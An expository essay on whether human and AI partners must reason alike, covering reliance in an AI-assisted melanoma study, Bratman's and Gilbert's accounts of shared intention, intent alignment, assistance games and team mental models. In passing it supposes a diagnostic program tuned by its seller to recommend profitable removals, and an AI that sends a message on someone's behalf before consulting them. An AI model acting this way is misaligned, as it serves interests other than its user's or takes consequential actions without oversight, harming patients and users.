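# Do human and AI partners need to think alike? Shared intentions, complementary strengths and over-reliance

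## What "thinking alike" can mean

A human-AI pair is one person and one AI system working on the same task, usually with the person making the final decision. For example, a dermatologist might examine a mole, read a program's assessment of a photograph of it, and then decide whether to remove it. Researchers disagree about whether the partners need to reason alike. Some argue that they must, because otherwise they cannot share a goal, coordinate or trust each other. Others argue that partners are useful to each other because their knowledge and mistakes differ.

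The dermatologist's case is real. In *Reply to*, a short response to commentators on their earlier study, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) report what happened when 109 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with help from a program that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Such a doctor and program can match or differ in their goals, their values and reasons, their concepts, their knowledge, and the cases they get wrong, so there is no single answer to whether they think alike.

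### Five ways to be alike

A goal is the outcome a partner works towards. The doctor wants to find the melanomas among the moles, and a program trained to do that serves the same goal. If the seller tuned the program to recommend more removals because removals bring in fees, its goal would differ from the doctor's, even if it used the same photographs and the same signs of disease. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a human example, a financial adviser who pushes whatever product earns the adviser the largest bonus. AI researchers use the term "intent alignment" when an AI is trying to do what the person it works for wants.

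Partners with the same goal can still weigh the outcomes differently. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that clinicians themselves differ in how they trade false positives against false negatives. A doctor who would remove twenty harmless moles to catch one melanoma will disagree with the recommendations of a program whose threshold allows only five, even though both look for the same signs of melanoma in the same photograph.

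An adviser can agree with a person's decision without sharing the values behind it, or share those values and recommend something else. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term decision alignment when an adviser recommends the option that a person's values favour, and reason alignment when the adviser justifies its advice by those values. Its example is a parent who puts family first and asks whether to take a promotion. An adviser may recommend keeping the family time because refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later, which matches the parent's decision but not the reason. Another may recommend the promotion because the extra money will help the parent care for the children in the long run, which matches the reason but not the decision. Park and colleagues had a language model write all four combinations for each of eight everyday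 dilemmas. Annotators who did not know the intended labels then had to identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time, so readers can tell the two kinds of alignment apart. In the clinic, a doctor and a program might both favour removal, the doctor because a missed melanoma can kill, while the program justifies it as saving a follow-up visit.

Concepts are the terms each partner uses to represent the case. A dermatologist sees an uneven border or a patch of blue. An image classifier may depend on patterns of pixels that clinicians have no word for, and still give the same answer for the same purpose. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* separates "cognitive AI", which models human perception, learning and decision-making, from "machine AI", which gets its performance from large-scale optimisation on data. How similar the concepts have to be depends on the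 level of description. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "how I think" could refer to anything from neural activity up to features and values, and suggest that users mostly look for the factors they would weigh themselves. Wies and colleagues designed their program to explain its verdicts in terms a dermatologist understands. This gives the pair a common vocabulary, but the program may not have used those terms to reach its verdict. Keswani and colleagues stress that an AI's explanation often does not accurately describe its computation.

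Partners can also differ in what they know. A program reads the pixels of an X-ray, while the radiologist can also talk to the patient and open the medical record. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) calls this information asymmetry. The dermatologist may have heard that the mole has doubled in size since spring. Typing that into a program able to use it would close the gap without changing either partner's goals, values or concepts. Partners can also know a lot or a little about each other. Team researchers use "shared mental model" for members' common knowledge of the task, the roles and each other. A partner model is narrower, covering only one partner's working picture of what the other knows, wants and will do. A doctor can know a great deal about the mole and still not know that the program does badly on skin types that were rare in its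 training images.

Finally, thinking alike can mean making the same mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues give an invented example with 25 cases, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15. Both are wrong on 5 of them, so someone who could always pick the partner with the right answer would make only 5 errors. If instead all 13 of the AI's errors fell among the human's 15, perfect picking would still leave 13 errors, and the human would contribute nothing. Two partners' accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far their errors overlap, which researchers call error correlation. In medicine the overlap can be small. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that when language models missed a diagnosis, individual physicians often got it right.

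Two readers may share a goal, values, concepts and information and still misjudge different moles, because one is tired and the other misreads glare in the photograph. They may also differ in all four and miss the same melanoma, if it looks harmless by every available sign. In practice, these five kinds of similarity are linked. Hemmer and colleagues trace different errors to unequal information and unequal ability to process it, so changing what a partner knows will often change where it errs. But the link is loose, so evidence that two partners share concepts is not enough to show that they make the same mistakes.

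### Judging, seeing advice, deciding

Most experiments on human-AI pairs borrow a procedure from the psychology of advice, the judge-advisor system. The person judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment read a hotel review, said whether it was genuine or fake and how sure they were, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this kind of sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Without the first answer, researchers could not tell whether the advice influenced the person or matched what the person already thought.

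If an answer can only be right or wrong, eight things can happen. The clinicians in the melanoma study produced 1,508 cases, which fall out like this in the counts of Wies and colleagues:

| First diagnosis | AI's advice | Final diagnosis | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 795 | agreement, kept |
| right | right | wrong | 58 | agreement, abandoned |
| right | wrong | right | 82 | correct self-reliance |
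| right | wrong | wrong | 64 | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 199 | correct reliance on the AI |
| wrong | right | wrong | 160 | under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 19 | shared mistake, corrected |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 131 | shared mistake, kept |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The program contradicted a correct first diagnosis 146 times, and clinicians followed the wrong advice in 64 of those cases (44%). It contradicted a wrong first diagnosis 359 times, and clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 160 (45%). Schemmer and colleagues turn the same counts into two scores, both of which would be 1 for a perfect user. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after right advice, here 199 of 359. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that a person keeps against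 wrong advice, here 82 of 146.

The clinicians saw the same lesions in separate sittings at least two weeks apart, so some of the changes in the table may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of advice. The 58 cases in which a clinician dropped a correct diagnosis that the program had confirmed may be examples, although Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused them.

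Researchers disagree about how to treat the last row. Schemmer and colleagues use a narrow count that leaves out every case in which person and AI agree at the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whom the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows them. An older, wider convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. This raises the melanoma study's count from 64 cases to 195. In the review, ten studies took each approach. The choice matters a lot for partners who think alike, because an AI that makes its user's mistakes rarely contradicts the user. There may then be hardly any over-reliance on the narrow count, even when many cases fall in the last row. From here on, counts of over-reliance are narrow unless a study uses the wider convention, and "shared mistakes" means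 the cases in the last two rows.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define augmentation as the pair doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair doing better than either the person or the AI alone. Their later automated review of the field, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses the same definitions. In the melanoma study, the clinicians were right 66% of the time by themselves and 73% with advice, while the program alone was right 80% of the time. The pair therefore showed augmentation but not synergy. A study that never tested the program alone could have reported the clinicians' improvement without showing that the program did better by itself.

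An average can also hide the harm that advice does to some people. The 15 best clinicians got 26 of 205 diagnoses wrong before advice and 38 after it. Some of this increase was to be expected, since the researchers chose these 15 by their accuracy, and any luck in the first round was unlikely to repeat.

### Two uses of "complementarity"

Much of the literature uses "complementarity" for what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as a pair having a lower error than either member, and notes that the two words mean the same thing. But "complementarity" can also mean the differences that might produce this result. Hemmer and colleagues start with a dictionary definition, "quality of being different but useful when combined", before turning to joint performance. Gonzalez and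 colleagues define complementarity by outcomes in their abstract, then use the word as the heading of a table column that matches human strengths to machine weaknesses.

Using one word for both difference and benefit makes it look as if the first automatically leads to the second. Hemmer and colleagues avoid this by separating complementarity potential from complementarity effect. In their 25-case example, the better partner makes 13 errors, so the potential is 13. The human could repair 8 of these, and the other 5 would need an answer that neither partner had at the start. If the pair ends up with 9 errors, the effect is 4. Below, "complementary strengths" means different knowledge, skills and typical mistakes, and "synergy" means the better joint result.

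### The case for similarity and the case for difference

The case for similarity rests on three claims. One is that a shared intention needs shared reasons. Two agents have a shared intention when they hold it together, as in "we intend to paint the house" or "we intend to find out what is wrong with this patient". Their agreement on the next step may not last if their reasons for it differ. The adviser who told the parent to refuse the promotion, so as to stay free for a bigger offer, will disagree with the parent when that offer arrives.

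Another claim is that coordination needs similar minds. To act together, partners have to anticipate each other. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, lists shared mental models and a common understanding of tasks and goals among the key factors that help them do this. Cleotilde Gonzalez, who studies human decision-making, and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari go beyond shared understanding and have proposed that AI that emulates human cognitive processes is essential to good joint decisions in changing situations. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* disputes their position.

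The third is that trust requires resemblance. Keswani and colleagues argue that when the stakes are high, some people may let an AI act in their place only if it reasons as they would with enough time and information. They asked 150 people to choose between equally accurate systems in 16 domains. In five, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting, a clear majority preferred the system with human-like reasoning. The survey described that system as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person", so the results are more direct evidence of a preference for human reasoning than for reasoning like one's own. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) comes closer to testing resemblance to the user. It found that people rated assistants that shared their opinions as more competent and more trustworthy.

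The one argument against all this is that a partner who makes the same mistakes as you adds nothing. If a clinician and a program always gave the same diagnosis, the clinician could switch the program off and lose only some reassurance. That reassurance may also do harm. When the clinician and the program were both wrong about a lesion, the clinician kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of 150 cases.

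Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, put the two cases into one model. A person who feels sure of a judgement keeps it. A person who feels unsure follows the AI with probability *r* = 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of "sure" cases on which the AI disagrees with the person. If an AI contradicts one in ten of a doctor's confident diagnoses, the doctor will follow it in 90% of the doubtful cases. If it contradicts half of them, the doctor will follow it in only 50%. To be followed more often, the AI should copy the doctor where the doctor is confident, even when the doctor is wrong. For its advice to be useful, it should also be right where the doctor is unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that in this model no single AI can be best at both whenever the two aims call for different programs, and they propose switching between two. The formula for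 *r* assumes that people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, so the trade-off exists only to the extent that they do.

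## Sharing an intention without sharing reasons

The philosopher Michael Bratman rejects the first argument for similarity, that a shared intention needs shared reasons. In a lecture on acting together, Bratman (2014) describes two people who paint their house, one because they can't stand the colour and the other because of the mildew. On his view, they still paint it together.

People can act side by side without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* takes an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece set in the park. Only the dancers are acting together. Searle and many others look for the difference in what the participants intend.

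### Bratman's five conditions

Bratman starts with one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month can leave most of the details open, but has to buy a ticket in time and has to pass up a trip to Paris in the same week. Having a plan puts pressure on people to find the means to carry it out and to avoid conflicts with it. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that the same pressures will make two people coordinate if each has intentions about what they do together and those intentions connect in the right way. He sets out five conditions. For the house painters they come to this:

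1. Each painter intends that the two of them paint the house. This is more than intending to do one's own share while expecting the other to do theirs, and it gives each a reason to help if the other gets stuck.
2. Each intends that the job gets done partly because the other intends it too. Bratman's contrast is a joint trip on which one traveller throws the other into the boot of the car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans mesh, and that they adjust to each other as they go. A plan to paint the whole house green doesn't mesh with a plan to paint it all purple. The painters needn't have settled on a colour yet, but each must want a plan that lets both succeed.
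4. Each will go on intending this only while the other does. Painting alone may be no fun, or the job may need two people, or they may have promised each other.
5. All of this is out in the open, so that each can know it about the other. Philosophers often call this common knowledge.

Bratman also uses the fourth condition to explain how I can intend that *we* paint, as the first condition requires, even though your part is up to you. He argues that if my intention helps keep yours going, I can be confident enough in your part to plan on it.

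In earlier work Bratman also described "shared cooperative activity". *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three features: the partners respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it.

None of these conditions concerns why either painter wants the house painted. Bratman offers them as sufficient for a shared intention, without claiming they are necessary. Because they are sufficient, a shared intention doesn't require shared reasons if two people can meet all five conditions while painting for different reasons.

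Some philosophers do think that acting together requires shared reasons. Christine Korsgaard holds that people who interact have to reason together, each treating the other's reasons as having force for both. Raimo Tuomela's later theory requires a group reason that all the participants share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample: legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable. I find it hard to deny that they act together.

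This tolerance has limits. If one person joins an activity to gain control over the other, it may no longer count as shared. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* add an exception for partners who know about the motive and are willing to go ahead anyway. If a seller had tuned a skin-lesion program to recommend profitable removals, a doctor's work with it might not count as shared if the doctor didn't know.

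A common objection is that Bratman's conditions are too demanding. The second and third require intentions about another person's intentions, which is a lot to expect of a small child helping to carry a table. The conditions are also a problem for anyone who thinks that children learn to understand other minds partly by doing things with others. If acting together already required that understanding, it couldn't explain how children acquire it.

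Bratman has two replies. The first is that the complicated contents may be implicit and show only in people's behavior, such as saying "oh darn it!" when they notice they have let their partner down. The second is that his conditions are only sufficient, so simpler agents may act together by some other mechanism. The second reply is safe, but it doesn't explain the child's case. It also allows for an AI that coordinates well with a person without having anything like human intentions.

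The theory also has limits of scale and authority. The philosopher Scott Shapiro objects that accounts made for duets and house painting can't explain what he calls massively shared agency, such as many people writing Wikipedia. Bratman himself restricts his theory to small groups in which nobody is in charge, "duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors". A human-AI pair in which the person makes the final decision is closer to an orchestra with a conductor. The fourth condition then applies mostly to the AI, which should stop when the person gives up on the task, while the person can often carry on without the AI.

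### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman's conditions leave out what the partners owe each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together when Jack speeds up so much that Sue can't keep pace. Sue has a right to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that Jack had an obligation to her to notice and slow down. Bratman can say that Jack is irrational if he still intends to walk with her, but that doesn't explain why Sue in particular has a right to complain, and not any passer-by who notices the inconsistency.

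Gilbert's rival account is based on joint commitment. Two people become jointly committed when each has openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other, and neither can then cancel the commitment alone. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* she sets three tests for a theory of shared intention, one of them about obligation, and argues that theories built from each partner's personal intentions have trouble meeting them.

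Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from the ordinary moral duty to meet expectations we have deliberately created. He denies that they are essential to acting together. The members of a string quartet could all be devotees of Ayn Rand who insist that they owe each other nothing, and still play beautifully. He also doubts that a lazy raider looting a village with a partner can have an obligation to loot harder. Gilbert replies that the raider does have one, of a special kind that isn't moral. Many philosophers find her ban on leaving without the other's consent too strong. A weaker version, in which partners owe each other something but may withdraw, might keep most of what her example shows.

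Whether partners need to think alike depends less on this dispute than it first seems. Jack may be walking for his heart and Sue for the company, and Gilbert's account allows this. It requires a common understanding that they are committed, while Bratman's requires plans that mesh. If one painter scrapes while the other paints, their plans differ, and the difference is useful as long as both plans can succeed.

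The accounts do suggest different requirements for an AI partner. An AI would need a good partner model to meet Bratman's conditions, or something close to them, because it can't mesh its plans with plans it doesn't know. On Gilbert's account, it would also have to be something that can owe a person its part. A doctor can reproach a colleague who abandons a case halfway through, but would be more likely to complain to the company that sold the program if a program did the same.

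### An assistant that does not want coffee

AI researchers have mostly worked on a less equal relationship, in which one side has the goals and the other helps. Many of them use the definition of intent alignment from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), under which an aligned AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is its operator.

The definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it is trying to get H what H wants. Learning that H prefers oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant would also try to ask questions when H would want it to, asking when a choice matters and guessing when an interruption would annoy H more than a mistake. The assistant doesn't have to like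 fruit or reason about it as H does to be aligned.

Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for an AI to try to do something, and he warns against equating an AI's motive with whatever its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but few people make that their aim. "What H wants" is even harder to define, since H may not know what they want.

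The assistance game puts a similar idea into mathematics. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. The paper identifies two faults in using this method to build a helper. First, a robot that watches a person in the morning will learn that people want coffee, but it should help the person get coffee instead of seeking it for itself. Second, the method treats the person as if they were acting alone, but people who know that a robot is watching can explain things or show it where the spare coffee is.

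In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a number, θ (theta), representing what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot initially knows only the possible values and how likely each is, and it learns more from what the human does. So the two share a goal from the start, although the robot doesn't yet know what it is.

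Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a game in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human acts first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that followed this example on its own larger scale would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when it could make 50 of each, worth 50. Mixing gives the robot ten extra items, which outweighs such a slight preference, but it gives the human none. So even if the robot knew the human's preference perfectly, it should act differently from the human.

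The robot doesn't know the preference, though, so the human has a reason to change too. If the robot assumes that the human simply makes whatever is worth most, it can infer only that θ is below a half when the human makes two staples. It then averages over the remaining values, acts as if θ were a quarter, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two items are worth the same.

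| Human makes | Robot acts as if θ is | Robot makes | Total value when θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.90 = 46.92 |
| one of each | 0.50 | 50 of each | 1.00 + 50.00 = 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

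Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulation. A robot learned from a simulated human's path across a grid, then had to find its own way to the valuable squares. In one condition, the human went straight to the best square and stayed there. In the other, it chose a path to inform the robot, which could mean visiting several good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot did better after the informative paths. No people took part, so the result concerns what a person could gain by teaching, not whether people teach this way.

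Both partners in these games benefit from knowing how the other will interpret or choose an action, not from resembling each other, but they may still need a convention. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* computes the best pair of strategies as if both sides could agree on them beforehand, which its conclusion describes as unrealistic. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows how much some prior agreement helps when the two sides have to learn separately over many rounds. Without it, their regret, the total reward they miss compared with a benchmark, grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If they start with a shared code that links the human's sequences of actions to strategies for the assistant, regret grows roughly as the square root of T. Leaving constants aside, regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 instead of 1,000. The partners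 can use this code, like a language, without having the same reasons for what they communicate.

The games are still far simpler than office work. Most earlier work used small grids, at most about ten possible preferences, and goals such as collecting lemons, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tries to solve the games at a larger scale. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that exact planning is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. The paper solves the full game only for problems in which one step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

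### Reading preferences from behaviour

The robot in the office-supplies game assumed that the human chooses well. Without some assumption about how the human chooses, it would have learned nothing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this problem is. It models a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

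An observer can't work out what someone values from behaviour alone. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Someone who makes two staples may value staples and choose well, value paperclips and reliably choose the worst option, or value neither and just happen to be built to make staples. Watching for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the observer does to help, there are preferences consistent with all of its evidence under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

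Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out a person who always chooses badly, strange as that hypothesis may seem, because simplicity can't separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. If we reverse both parts of the right explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only the few symbols needed to reverse them.

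Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the right one. "She wants whatever she does" needs no list of biases, while a realistic account would have to include, for example, how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for things, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that these absurd explanations are simpler is a conjecture, but the point about opposites doesn't depend on it. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one.

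People judge what others want and when they've made a mistake all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions.

The observer in this proof lacks a correct description of the planner. A system can use a description of someone's errors without making those errors itself, so the proof doesn't show that only a mind like ours could understand us. Sharing the errors can also do harm. Suppose that θ is 0.9, so that the human much prefers paperclips, and that the human always chooses the worst option. They make two staples. A robot with the right description infers the preference for paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 81. If the robot also planned as the human does, it would choose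 the worst option for them, 90 staples, worth 9.

Realistic errors are less extreme, but a robot still needs some idea of them. In a further simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how well the robot expected the human to choose. The robot did best when it expected something between random and perfect choices. It learned nothing from the human's actions if it assumed they were random, and if it assumed they were perfect, too many different preferences would lead to the same path.

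The better argument for resemblance is that people may get the description by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which an AI with a very different mind couldn't do. It would have to learn from what people say about their wants and regrets. But speaking is behaviour too, and someone who takes "I wish I hadn't bought that" as a sign of a mistake has already made a normative assumption. So an AI needs a standard that agrees with ours for telling errors from preferences, and it can't get one by observation alone. Having that standard is a narrow kind of thinking alike. An AI could have it without making the errors, just as an editor can know which slips a writer tends to make without making them.

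There is also no single human standard for an AI to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about a puzzle of rational choice after hearing an argument. An AI that used its user's standard would have to follow such changes or choose between the user's earlier and later views. How well an AI can describe its partner is a separate question, which researchers have begun to study by testing partner models in cooperative games.

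### Which adviser people choose

What people prefer in a partner may differ from what partners need according to the philosophical accounts. Park and colleagues, whose work on decision alignment and reason alignment was discussed earlier, asked 121 adults in the United States and Britain to choose between AI advisers. Each participant first filled in a questionnaire about their values, and their answers determined how three advisers would respond to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, a second matched only the decision, and the third gave matching reasons but for the opposite option.

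In one dilemma, the participant must choose between going to their friend Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If they scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, the third adviser tells them to stay at home and argues that caring for Maya also means keeping up the friendship without overstretching themselves.

When participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar dilemma, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared only their reasons, 31% to the one that matched them fully, and 29% to the one that shared only their decision. Between the two advisers that recommended the option participants favoured, the one with matching reasons led by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Participants liked the combination of a familiar value and an unexpected conclusion, not simply shared reasons. Perhaps they wanted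 to hear the best case against what they were inclined to do, in terms they could accept.

A less flattering interpretation is possible because Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do. Someone who generally puts friends first may still think it sensible to stay at home before a big presentation, in which case the adviser with the "opposed" decision agreed with them.

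Preferences changed when participants considered giving the same advisers something to do. They imagined consulting an adviser on six new tasks, such as making an apology or screening job candidates, or letting it do those tasks for them. They also chose whether an adviser should draft replies to friends who wanted advice. Compared with the first part, preference shifted 12.9 points towards the fully matching adviser and away from the one that shared only their reasons. The fully matching adviser then led by 6 points, which is within the range of chance, so no adviser clearly won.

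Participants refused every adviser in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about letting the AI act. The rise from 12% to 38% is the most informative result, because the tasks were the same. Participants with stronger priorities among their values, as measured by questionnaire, also refused more often for consulting and drafting, although each was offered an adviser that matched those values. Matching someone's values is evidently not enough for an AI to get their permission to act.

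These tasks were all hypothetical, so no adviser actually sent a message or rejected a candidate. Participants chose without seeing how any of the advisers would handle the new task. They also had to pick someone in the first part but could refuse in the second. The shift between the two parts may reflect the change of task, or not seeing the advisers' answers, as much as the AI's greater freedom.

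### Reasons as evidence about new cases

Someone who accepts everything Bratman says can still argue that shared reasons matter, because they are evidence of what a partner will do in cases that nobody has discussed. If the painters find rotten boards under the old paint, the one who hates the mildew will want to replace them, while the one who hates the colour will be happy to paint over them. Their plans meshed until then but now conflict, as anyone who knew their reasons could have predicted.

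Bratman's painters can deal with this by stopping to talk, because each intends that their plans mesh. An AI that sends the apology first and reports afterwards gives the person no chance to discuss it beforehand. The argument from evidence is therefore strongest for delegated work in unfamiliar situations, and weaker for advice, which a person can read and reject.

If people treated reasons as evidence in this way, participants in Park and colleagues' study should have preferred the fully matching adviser to the one that shared only their decisions, especially when the AI was to act for them. But the difference in letting the AI act was 1 point in favour of the adviser that shared only their decisions, with a margin of about 12 points either way. This doesn't support the idea, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out, and people may in any case fail to use evidence that would help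 them.

How good the evidence is depends on whether an AI's stated reasons drive what it does. Often they don't, as Keswani and colleagues stress, so an adviser can talk about friendship while something else determines its choices. Different reasons can also be good evidence if they are known. Rival legislators, for example, predict each other's votes quite well. Shared reasons make prediction easier, because a person can often predict a partner by asking what they would do themselves. With an AI whose reasons differ or are hard to make out, the person has to learn how it behaves by watching it handle similar cases, or keep the final say.

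## What human teams need in common and where difference helps them

People who have worked together for years often coordinate with very little talk. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed this in expert military teams around 1990 and suggested that it was possible because the members understood the job in similar ways. Research that followed up their idea produced much of the evidence that people need to think alike to coordinate. The same field also has evidence that difference helps. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) opens with two contradictory mottoes. The basketball player Bill Walton wanted the whole team on the same page, while General George Patton warned that "If everyone is thinking alike, then somebody isn't thinking."

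### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's picture of how something behaves, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Team members share a mental model to the extent that their pictures match. According to Lim and Klein (2006), theorists expect shared mental models to help team members coordinate when time is short and they have little chance to talk.

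Researchers separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the team. A task model covers the duties, equipment and conditions of the work, while a team model covers who does what and how the members depend on each other. Two surgeons might have the same task model for an operation but different team models, because each expects the other to count the swabs.

The match is hard to measure, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus call measurement "the thorn in the side" of this research in a companion paper on the subject. In one common method, each member rates how closely each pair of concepts from the task is related, so ten concepts require 45 ratings. A program such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network, and drops the direct link between two concepts if a chain of closer links already connects them. Researchers then compare the networks. If two pilots' networks have 12 links each and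 share 8, there are 16 different links across both networks, and the similarity is 8/16, or 0.5.

Other researchers ask team members how much they agree with statements such as "We understand each other". This is much quicker, but it measures whether members think they understand each other, and they can be wrong.

In a classic study, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat simulator on a personal computer. Each student worked alone to fill in ratings that measured their mental models, once for the task and once for the team. Pairs with more similar models of either kind went on to work together better and perform better. The quality of the teamwork fully accounted for the link between similarity and performance. Among pairs that worked together equally well, those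 with more similar models performed no better. We would expect this if similarity helps people coordinate. But the researchers measured similarity rather than changing it, so something else, such as greater skill with computers, may have produced both the similarity and the better results.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies covering 3,738 teams and found that shared mental models correlated with performance at 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. This figure combines how well members' models matched each other (0.30) with how well they matched the correct model, usually an expert's (0.34). The two are hard to separate because if two pilots' models both match the expert's, they also match each other. Part of the apparent benefit of thinking alike may therefore be a benefit of being right.

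### Knowing who knows what

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described a different arrangement, transactive memory, which he first studied in couples. If one partner remembers the birthdays and the other remembers how the boiler works, neither has to know both, as long as each knows whom to ask. Gupta and colleagues, in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, describe its two components as the members' own knowledge and skills and their beliefs about who knows what.

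Teams with transactive memory divide up what they need to remember and know who knows what. Researchers usually look for three signs of it: members specialise, trust each other's specialist knowledge, and coordinate smoothly when they need it. These take time together to develop. Strangers who try to recall something jointly tend to remember less than the same number of people who work separately and pool their answers. According to *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, this loss disappears among couples and friends, possibly because each relies on the other to remember some things. Teams whose members trained together have also outperformed teams whose members trained separately.

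In the studies that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled, transactive memory correlated more strongly with team performance (0.44) than shared mental models did (0.32). The gap was wider for the quality of teamwork (0.62 against 0.29). Cohesion and good teamwork accounted for 11.6% of the variation in performance between teams, and adding both kinds of team knowledge raised this to 18.4%.

The evidence that distributed knowledge helps teams more than common knowledge is weak, because only four of the 65 studies looked at both. The rest differed in their methods, samples and settings as well as in the kind of knowledge they measured. Studies of transactive memory also relied on scales on which members rated how reliable their colleagues were and how easy they were to coordinate with. Members who give high ratings on these scales are already describing a team that works well.

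DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similar mental models correlated more strongly with performance in decision-making teams (0.40) than in action teams, such as surgical teams and military crews (0.25). Transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance in action teams (0.47) than in decision-making teams (0.30). They had expected the opposite in both cases. A doctor consulting an AI is more like a small decision-making team than a flight crew, and in decision-making teams similar models did at least as well as transactive memory. These two estimates rest on nine and six studies, too few to say which is better.

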